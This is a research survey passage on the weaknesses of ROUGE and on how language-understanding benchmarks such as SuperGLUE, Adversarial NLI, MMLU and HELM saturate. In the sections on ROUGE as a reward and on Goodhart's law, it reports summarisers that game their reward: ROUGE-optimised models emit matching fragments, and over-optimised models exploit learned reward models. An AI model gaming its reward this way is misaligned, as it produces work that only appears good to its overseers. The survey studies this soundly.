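In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that language models had reached human level on CNN / Daily Mail and on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries. *DecipherPref* (2023) concludes that researchers can no longer assume, without asking people, that a reference is better than a system's output. When the output is better, a summary that is more similar to the reference may even be worse.

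### How the choice of reference changes the ranking

Even a good reference is only one of many possible summaries. When Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to mark the important sentences in each article, an average of 5.4 sentences per article were marked by at least one person, but only 0.6 were marked by three or more.

Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, measured what this variety does to system rankings. They used SummEval's articles, which have 11 references each, along with two other datasets. For each article they drew one reference at random, scored all the systems and ranked them. They repeated this 100 times and calculated how well the rankings agreed with one another. On SummEval, with 16 older systems and four language models, the average τ was:

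| Metric | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 |

(BLEURT is a metric based on a version of BERT that its developers trained on human ratings.)

A τ of 0.51 means that about a quarter of the system pairs change order when one set of references is replaced with another equally legitimate set. A paper with one reference per article reports only one of these possible rankings. However, the experiment used only 100 articles, so it probably overstates how unstable a ranking is on the full CNN / Daily Mail test set, where averaging over 11,490 articles would cancel more of the variation.

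The results on the other datasets varied. On GUMSum, which has 48 documents from 12 genres, ROUGE-1 had a τ of about 0.5 and ROUGE-L about 0.35. On DUC 2004's very short summaries, both had a τ close to 1. Each of these comparisons included only four systems, so swapping two of them in a ranking changes τ considerably.

More references made the rankings more stable, especially when Casola and colleagues averaged scores across them. When they kept only the best match, ROUGE needed five to ten references on SummEval to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Lin's advice to use the average for summaries therefore still holds.

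Three students of computational linguistics also rated the GUMSum summaries. GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-1 score of the four language models, 47.0, while the others scored between 43.5 and 45.0. The students gave it the lowest ratings for coherence and relevance, but the highest for consistency. The differences in ratings were small, and at the level of individual summaries no metric correlated more than weakly with the ratings.

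The students rated most of these 2024 models slightly above the human writers. GUMSum's references, unlike many in CNN / Daily Mail, were written as summaries under detailed guidelines, so bad references can't fully explain why ROUGE failed to identify the better summaries.

### What ROUGE is still good for

ROUGE remains common. Casola and colleagues found it in 79% of the summarisation papers from three language-processing conferences in 2023 and 2024. The metric needs little computing power, adapts fairly easily to other languages, and gives the same result if the settings stay the same.

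Human evaluation is expensive and can be unreliable. SummEval needed 12,800 sets of ratings to cover 100 articles, and its crowdworkers' ratings were misleading. So a small, careless human study is not necessarily better evidence than ROUGE.

ROUGE can separate very bad systems from good ones. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs are well above chance, and Deutsch and colleagues find it unsurprising that a system ahead by 5 to 10 points is usually the better one. They argue that steady gains over several years probably reflect real improvement, even if many of the individual gains do not.

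This defence works best for systems of the same kind, trained on the same references. A large gap between a fine-tuned model and a prompted language model may only mean that one of them has learned the references' style. Within a single project, ROUGE is a reasonable way to detect faults. If a summariser's score drops by 10 points after a code change, something has probably broken, and the developer should read some of the summaries to find out what. The developer learns almost nothing about the summaries' quality from a half-point rise.

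## What happens when ROUGE is a training target or is used outside summarisation

Lin validated ROUGE for ranking summarisation systems by their average scores. Researchers have since used it to train summarisers, to label answers to questions as right or wrong, and to test whether a model has forgotten a text.

### ROUGE as a reward

A summariser normally learns by predicting each next word of a reference summary. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes whole summaries, a reward function scores them, and training makes the word choices that led to high scores more likely. The reward can be any number, including a ROUGE score.

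Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as the reward. For each training article, their model wrote one summary by always taking the most probable word and another by sampling words at random according to their probabilities. Training then minimised:

loss = (ROUGE-L of most probable summary − ROUGE-L of sampled summary) × Σ log p(sampled word)

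If the sampled summary scores higher, the bracket is negative, so minimising the loss makes the summary's words more probable. A lower score makes them less probable.

The team compared ordinary training, training on ROUGE-L alone, and a mixture of the two on CNN / Daily Mail. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
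|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-1 by 2.9 points, several times the gain a typical paper reports, and produced by far the least readable summaries. One of them, about a motor race, scores 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the ordinary model's version. The higher-scoring summary ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", and it contains "Button has out-qualified", which matches two words of the reference but names the wrong driver.

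ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. It led to summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

The mixture had the best human ratings, so ROUGE can be a useful part of a training objective when another part keeps the text fluent. But the mixture beat ordinary training by only about 0.3 points on each rating, so the evidence for this benefit is much weaker than the evidence that training on ROUGE-L alone reduces readability.

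### Rewards learned from people

Reinforcement learning relies on scores for individual summaries, and ROUGE is least reliable at that level. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN / Daily Mail articles. The summary-level Spearman correlation was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. Of the summaries classed as good by their ROUGE-1 scores, people had rated only 39% as good.

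Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings. It reads an article and a summary, without any reference, and outputs a number r. For two summaries A and B of the same article, the model's estimate that people prefer A is:

P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit the human ratings. On summaries held back from training, the model's correlation with the ratings was 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it picked as good were good.

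The most direct comparison of the two rewards used the same abstractive system. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The sample is small, but the difference in ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.006). People preferred the system with the lower ROUGE score.

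In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Labellers compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices, then used its scores to train a summariser by reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate references.

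The team also checked how often ROUGE and the reward model agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model:

| Model that wrote the summaries | Another labeller | Reward model | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, imitation only | 69% | 71% | 58% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, imitation only | 71% | 70% | 57% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback | 60% | 62% | 50% |

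On pairs of summaries from the best model, ROUGE predicted which one labellers preferred no better than chance. Labellers also agreed with each other less often on these pairs, so they were probably harder to judge, but the reward model still did better than chance.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how strongly summaries could be optimised for ROUGE and for reward models before quality fell. They used best-of-N, in which a model writes N summaries of a post and the researchers keep the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. They raised N as far as 2,048 and plotted how often labellers preferred the chosen summary to the reference. If a score measured quality perfectly, this preference rate would never fall as N increased. With ROUGE, the rate peaked at a smaller N than with any of the reward models, at a substantially lower level, and then declined faster.

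Even perfect optimisation of ROUGE could at best reproduce the reference, so the result could never be better than the reference.

### Goodhart's law and its limits

These results are examples of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Selection explains part of the effect. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A summary that scores 2 points above average will, on average, be only 1 point better than average, because high scores are partly due to chance. Such error shrinks the gains from optimisation but never makes quality fall. Quality falls, as readability did in the 2017 experiment, only when optimisation finds texts that the measure systematically overrates, such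 as strings of matching fragments.

Learned rewards have similar weaknesses. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised lightly against an early reward model, the summaries improved. Much stronger optimisation made them worse, until higher predicted scores corresponded to lower human preference. One summary from an over-optimised model begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and the model's summaries of other posts follow much the same template.

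Gao and colleagues measured this pattern with a large reward model standing in for people and smaller ones trained on its choices. They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. For best-of-N, the true reward followed:

R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward rises until d = α / (2β), then falls, and returns to its starting value at d = α / β. Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better results.

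Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of data. With M human comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Once the amount of optimisation, K, passes about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimisation stops helping and may do harm. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to about a million. The experiments used a large model in place of people, so the exact curves for human preferences may differ.

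The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train directly on human preferences. Moderate optimisation still helped in several of these experiments, so Goodhart's law doesn't mean that using a measure as a target is always harmful. The practical problem is knowing when to stop, which requires fresh human judgments.

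### Labelling answers as right or wrong

Language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, known as hallucinations, and researchers have built detectors to flag them. To test a detector, they need to know which answers are false. Many studies have used ROUGE to decide, counting an answer as false if its ROUGE-L F1 with a reference answer is below 0.3.

This rule fails for simple arithmetic reasons. If the reference is one word and a correct answer of n words contains it, recall is 1 and precision is 1/n, so:

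F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

If the answer has five words, its F1 is 0.33 and it passes, but with six words its F1 is 0.29 and it counts as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which tested this practice, gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Its F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. On another question, the false answer "23 episodes" passes because it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

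The study took questions from three datasets and had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer them. It then scored six detectors twice, once with ROUGE labels and once with labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer was factually correct. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gets 0.5. The averages over the three datasets, with answer length added as a baseline, were:

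| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
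| *Answer length alone* | *0.790* | *0.643* | *0.908* | *0.644* |

(The first three detectors measure the model's uncertainty: semantic entropy, for example, is how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. The next three use the model's internal representations.)

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat every detector on both models. The formula predicts this, since a long answer gets a low F1 whether or not it is true. Eigenscore and eRank correlate strongly with length (0.76 to 0.89), which probably explains why they did so well with ROUGE labels and so much worse with the judge's. Length was still somewhat useful with the judge's labels because false answers tended to be longer, but semantic entropy was clearly better.

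All six detectors scored lower on Mistral, but three improved on Llama. Perplexity's score fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to one dataset. The study reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that percentage is relative to the new score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

Repetition has a similar effect to length. "In 1813" has an F1 of 0.67 against "1813". Written three times, it has an F1 of 0.29 and is labelled a "hallucination", though it still gives the right year. In the study, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no information.

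The threshold and the answer format cause much of the trouble. On TriviaQA, one of the datasets, Mistral was prompted without examples and answered 65% of the questions correctly according to the judge, but only 29% according to ROUGE. For Llama, prompted with five short sample answers, the figures were much closer, at 69% and 64%. Without a threshold, ROUGE scores ranked correct answers above false ones fairly well, and better than four other automatic metrics, including BERTScore.

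Human annotators gave the judge some support. They agreed with ROUGE 40% of the time when it marked an answer as false, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini. But the study chose these 200 answers from cases where the two methods disagreed, so the 40% does not estimate ROUGE's reliability on ordinary answers.

### Testing what a model has memorised or forgotten

Developers sometimes want to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers call this unlearning, and ROUGE-L recall is a common test of whether it worked. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), for example, gives the model a question or the opening of a text, compares its output with the correct answer or the real continuation, and counts a lower score as better forgetting.

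Word overlap is the right thing to measure when the concern is copying, as in the tests for leaked benchmark data. If a publisher wants to know whether a model can still recite a novel, a verbatim passage should score high and a close paraphrase should score low. Even then, the score needs a baseline, such as the score of a similar model that never trained on the text, because two English passages on the same subject share many words in the same order. Long unbroken matches are stronger evidence of copying than the scattered matches that ROUGE-L accepts.

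When the aim is to remove a fact from a model, ROUGE recall can be high after the fact is gone and low while it remains. Suppose the reference answer is "The author was born in Taipei". A model that has lost the fact and guesses "The author was born in Lisbon" has a recall of 5/6, while a model that retains it and replies "Taipei" has a recall of 1/6. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) found both kinds of error on TOFU, a benchmark that tests unlearning with questions about fictitious authors.

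Wrongly concluding that a model has forgotten something is the more dangerous error, because a developer may then release a model that still reveals private information. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a case in which ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 after unlearning, even though the reworded answer still revealed the sensitive detail.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested ROUGE on sixty models with controlled training, of which thirty had learned the TOFU facts in question and thirty had not. ROUGE separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79, so when one model from each group was compared, the model without the knowledge scored higher about one time in five.

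Some researchers have therefore switched to LLM judges. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L and an LLM judge with human judgments on 360 questions, and found that ROUGE-L matched the human judgments poorly while the LLM judge matched them closely. Replacing ROUGE with the judge also changed which unlearning methods scored best. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also uses an LLM judge instead of what it calls "brittle ROUGE-style matching".

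A better grader can't detect knowledge that the question fails to bring out. Singh and colleagues also asked each question in 15 paraphrased forms, with and without unrelated examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. This raised the measured remaining knowledge in unlearned models by up to 43%. It also raised the original model's score by 31%, since more attempts give any model more chances to answer correctly. An unlearned model's score is therefore best compared with the original's under the same procedure.

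## How later language-understanding benchmarks responded

The researchers who built GLUE's successors disagreed about what had gone wrong with it. Some thought the tasks were too easy for pre-trained models. Others blamed the way people had written the items, the narrow range of knowledge the tasks required, or the practice of averaging all the results into one score. Each diagnosis led to a different kind of benchmark, and within a few years several of these also left models little room to improve.

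### Harder tasks: SuperGLUE

Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE in 2019, when systems had little room left to improve on GLUE. They asked other researchers to propose tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but current systems could not, and received about 30 proposals. They rejected many for licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They also excluded some text-generation tasks because they didn't trust ROUGE and BLEU. They then compared a BERT-based system with human annotators on each remaining task, and dropped tasks that people needed extensive training to do or that BERT already did well.

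BERT eliminated most of the candidates. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, report that it already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on the large majority of the submitted tasks. (Bowman was also on the SuperGLUE team.) Eight tasks survived:

| Task | What the system must do | BERT with extra training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
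| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | Decide whether a text entails a clause that it contains | 87.6 | 97.4 |
| COPA | Choose the more plausible cause or effect | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false | 47.1 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a statement about a news article | 71.7 | 91.5 |
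| RTE | Decide whether one text entails another (kept from GLUE) | 79.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| **Average** | | **71.5** | **89.8** |

(CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD each have two metrics, which the table averages.)

The extra training used related datasets, such as MNLI for the entailment tasks. Without it, BERT scored 69.0. On WSC, BERT scored slightly below the 65.1 that a system gets by always giving the most common answer.

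SuperGLUE also closed some of GLUE's loopholes. Its WSC task is the pronoun task that appeared in GLUE as WNLI, but without the overlap between training and development sentences. The rules forbid systems to share information between test items, which prevents the ranking trick that had inflated QNLI scores. They also forbid using the unlabelled test data in development, which Vega v1's developers later did on GLUE.

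Wang and colleagues expected the gap between BERT and people on SuperGLUE to be hard to close. But in January 2021, VentureBeat reported that two systems, Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena, had passed the human score. Bowman told the outlet that SuperGLUE probably couldn't detect progress beyond a small remaining margin. A few months later, he and Dahl described all eight of its tasks as effectively saturated.

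The way SuperGLUE's tasks were selected helps explain why the benchmark remained informative for less than two years. Tasks qualified if people did well on them after brief training and BERT, a model from 2018, did poorly, but this did not guarantee that a larger model would also do poorly. Some test sets were again very small, with 500 items in COPA, 250 in CB and 146 in WSC. At 95% accuracy on WSC, the margin of error is about ±3.5 points, so scores on the task could barely be used to rank strong systems even before they reached the ceiling.

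### Items that a current model gets wrong: Adversarial NLI

Another approach was to build a benchmark from items that models got wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave crowdworkers a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but would fool a model. The model answered immediately. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third settled any disagreement. Only confirmed errors went into the development and test sets.

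After each round, the team trained a stronger model on the new data and started again. The target was BERT in round 1 and groups of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. The models became harder to fool, with confirmed errors falling from 18% of the items written in round 1 to about 8% in round 2 and 9% in round 3, which also used a wider range of texts.

Each test set has 1,000 or 1,200 items with balanced labels, so guessing scores about 33%. The MNLI column gives accuracy on the matched development set:

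| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (target in round 1) | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| XLNet | All, including Adversarial NLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | All, including Adversarial NLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | All, including Adversarial NLI | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

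Annotation artifacts shrank but did not disappear. A model that sees only the hypothesis still beats guessing by 9 to 16 points, compared with about 27 on MNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, the full RoBERTa model is only 2 or 3 points better than the hypothesis-only version, so it gains little from reading the passage. Nie and colleagues conclude that the items were too hard for the models of the time. The items were still useful as training data, since replacing part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with the same amount of adversarial data left accuracy on those datasets about the same or slightly higher.

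### Are adversarial items tied to the target model?

Bowman and Dahl mainly object that a system can do well on such a test by making different mistakes from the target model rather than fewer. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of ordinary items wrong, and their errors are independent. On a test made only of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although they are equally accurate on ordinary items. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the data the target was trained on.

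The first two rows of the table show this effect. BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on the same data, and RoBERTa scored 4 points higher on MNLI. It scored 48 points higher than BERT on round 1, where the items were ones BERT had gotten wrong, but 7 points lower on round 3, where the items were ones other RoBERTa models had gotten wrong. A ranking based on either round alone would be misleading.

Selecting examples that a model gets wrong also distorts what the test covers. If the target model already handles negation well, workers will rarely fool it with negation, and the test may not reveal that a new model handles negation badly. Bowman and Dahl therefore recommend ordinary test sets for routine evaluation, with occasional contests in which people try to fool each competing system.

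In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) respond to several of these concerns. Dynabench is a website where people try to write items that a live model gets wrong, over as many rounds as needed. Its first four tasks were NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several models with different designs as targets, and testing systems on every round as well as on good fixed datasets. They acknowledge that no choice of targets can represent models that don't exist yet.

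They also admit that the approach is expensive. An Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. The extra cost would be worthwhile if the data stayed useful for more than twice as long. The method is less suited to text generation because it needs a clear rule for when a model is wrong, which a ROUGE score doesn't provide.

*Dynatask* (2022) describes projects on the platform by outside teams from Oxford, Sheffield and the Alan Turing Institute, including one on hate expressed through emoji. But some task owners used only the leaderboard and scoring service and had not yet collected new items, so their benchmarks were as static as GLUE. Adversarial NLI's three rounds are also now a fixed, public dataset. Keeping a benchmark dynamic depends on someone continuing to pay for new rounds.

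### Wider knowledge: MMLU and BIG-bench

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, mainly tests the specialist knowledge that GLUE and SuperGLUE deliberately excluded. It has about 14,000 four-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Models see at most a few examples before answering, so they can't learn patterns in a dataset's labels from thousands of training items, as they could on GLUE.

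GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, and by 2024 the leading models were close to 90%, roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts in each subject. MMLU left room for improvement for three or four years, longer than GLUE or SuperGLUE did. Part of the remaining gap came from errors in the test, such as wrong answer keys, which researchers who rechecked a sample estimated affected more than 6% of the questions. Two revised versions followed, the corrected MMLU-Redux and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten choices per question.

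BIG-bench (2022) aimed for variety. More than 400 researchers contributed 204 tasks, including choosing chess moves, solving logic puzzles and guessing a film from emoji. Few developers ran all of them, and most attention moved to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. The 2022 paper that introduced it also reported that a model prompted to reason step by step beat the average rater on 17 of the 23. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind released BIG-Bench Extra Hard because leading models had nearly perfect scores on many of the older tasks.

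Broader benchmarks therefore took longer to saturate, but they still saturated. Averaging also remained a problem, since a model can do well on MMLU overall despite a large weakness in a single subject.

### Several measures in place of one average: HELM

SuperGLUE had already introduced a second measure by requiring entrants to run their systems on Winogender, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. The "gender parity" score is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives the same answer to both sentences. A system that always gives the same answer scores 100, so the score means little without accuracy. BERT, for example, had a parity of 97.8 but an accuracy of 51.7%, close to guessing. Bowman and Dahl found that most papers with SuperGLUE test scores left out the Winogender results.

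Stanford researchers launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022. It reduces this kind of selective reporting because its organisers run the models themselves. The first version tested 30 models on 16 core sets of tasks and, where possible, reported seven measures for each set: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Users can therefore see, for example, when the most accurate model is poorly calibrated.

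HELM's other measures do not make its accuracy scores more trustworthy. It included MMLU and SuperGLUE's BoolQ, with their flaws, and scored CNN / Daily Mail summaries with ROUGE-2. HELM has no single saturation date because its organisers keep adding models and tests, and the individual datasets saturate at different times.

Dynabench took a similar approach by letting users set the weights. *Dynaboard* (2021) describes a scoring service in which each task's owners choose the datasets and decide how much each dataset and metric counts. The average still depends on these choices, but they are now visible.

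### How common is saturation?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, Adversarial NLI and MMLU. It calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far below that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated. Neither definition requires human-level performance, because two models can both outscore people and still differ measurably.

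Their saturation index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, both as fractions. For a test with n items:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. With an SE of 0.034, R is 0.01 / 0.034 = 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

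The same formula gives about 0.96 for GLUE in January 2022, when the top five systems scored between 91.0 and 91.3. This calculation treats the GLUE score as an accuracy over all 425,000 test items. Using fewer items would make the index higher.

Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

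The index can't show whether scores are near a benchmark's ceiling, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%, which looks more like stagnation by the study's own definition. LiveBench's organisers regularly replace its questions, so its high index also shows that fresh questions don't guarantee that a benchmark can separate the best models.

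The formula also divides by √n instead of n, as the usual standard error does, so it treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, MATH-500's index would be 0.14, which counts as low. When they applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, but their order changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29.

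### What predicts saturation?

Older benchmarks and those with fewer test items tended to be more saturated. Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included several other properties. The evidence on age is modest, since 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this simple trend was not statistically significant.

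The result for size follows partly from how the index is defined, because with the same scores, a larger n gives a smaller SE and so a lower index. The finding is still of some use, since larger tests can detect smaller differences, but it is not independent evidence that they last longer.

Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping test data private, and conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so a large benefit remains possible. Keeping answers private also protects against leaks, which can make scores misleading long before a benchmark saturates.

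Benchmarks with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the groups differed so much in age that the comparison is uncertain. The study gives BIG-Bench Hard as an example of an unsaturated benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect scores that prompted its replacement. The discrepancy may arise because published leaderboards are often incomplete or out of date, a limitation Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge.

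### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Bowman and Dahl argue that a sound benchmark should meet four requirements, and that in 2021 no benchmark for a broad, difficult language task met them all.

The first is validity, which requires that a system with a better score be better at the task. The data must cover the full range of language in the chosen setting and be free enough of artifacts that a system can't approach human scores without the intended skill. Bowman and Dahl see problems with all the usual sources of test items. Experts tend to write items about phenomena they already study, crowdworkers repeat easy patterns, and naturally occurring text often tests factual knowledge more than language.

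The second is reliable labels. Careful checking can remove plain mistakes, but some items have more than one reasonable answer. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some people would disagree. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in about 20% of NLI items. On such items, as on GLUE's Quora questions, a model can outscore people by learning how annotators usually answer. Benchmark designers can discard such items or ask systems to predict how people's answers divide.

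The third is statistical power, which becomes harder to achieve as systems improve. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes a twentieth of the errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say detecting the second gain takes about a hundred times as much test data. The standard-error formula suggests about 12 times, because the variance also shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a test set of 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

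The fourth is that a benchmark should not reward harmful social bias. Since no single test can cover every kind of bias, they recommend separate bias tests alongside the main benchmark, and rules requiring people to report the results.

These criteria are more useful than difficulty alone. SuperGLUE was harder than GLUE but still had small test sets. Adversarial NLI was harder still, but its scores were tied to particular models.

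### Can a fixed set of tasks measure general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that better construction or more tasks can't turn a benchmark into a test of language understanding in general, because any dataset is finite and comes from a particular place, time and group of people. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but its rooms hold an arbitrary selection, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

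GLUE is one of Raji and colleagues' two main examples. Its creators chose tasks from existing datasets, whereas a systematic test would begin with a theory of the skills that understanding requires and then choose tasks to cover them. (Raji and colleagues also say that the tasks came from 30 proposals, but that was true of SuperGLUE.) GLUE's tasks mix knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit. Averaging treats equal scores on different tasks as equally good, although 80% may be adequate for identifying irises and disastrous for identifying edible mushrooms.

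Raji and colleagues also object to how people use the results. When DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, Microsoft called it "an important milestone toward general AI". The researchers would rather keep benchmarks for specific, practical tasks, and study broader abilities with purpose-built test suites, error analysis and experiments that remove parts of a system.

Bowman and Dahl agree that nobody can prove that a concrete benchmark measures an abstract skill. They answer that researchers can evaluate models only on concrete data, so they should make the link as strong as they can. A finite test can also indicate how well models will do on items it doesn't contain. The models that raised GLUE scores in 2018 and 2019 also did much better on school reading exams, which GLUE doesn't contain. This supports using GLUE as a sample of related tasks, but not treating a high score as proof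 of general understanding. Raji and colleagues' criticism therefore applies more strongly to the name and the publicity than to careful comparisons between systems.

### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended thing, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper.

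In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models similarly, and a benchmark for something else should produce a less similar ranking.

The capability benchmarks failed the second part of this test. For example, a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often ranked models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same ability did, so the labels may add little information. Reasoning and knowledge may still be distinct, because using more data and computing power tends to improve both at once.

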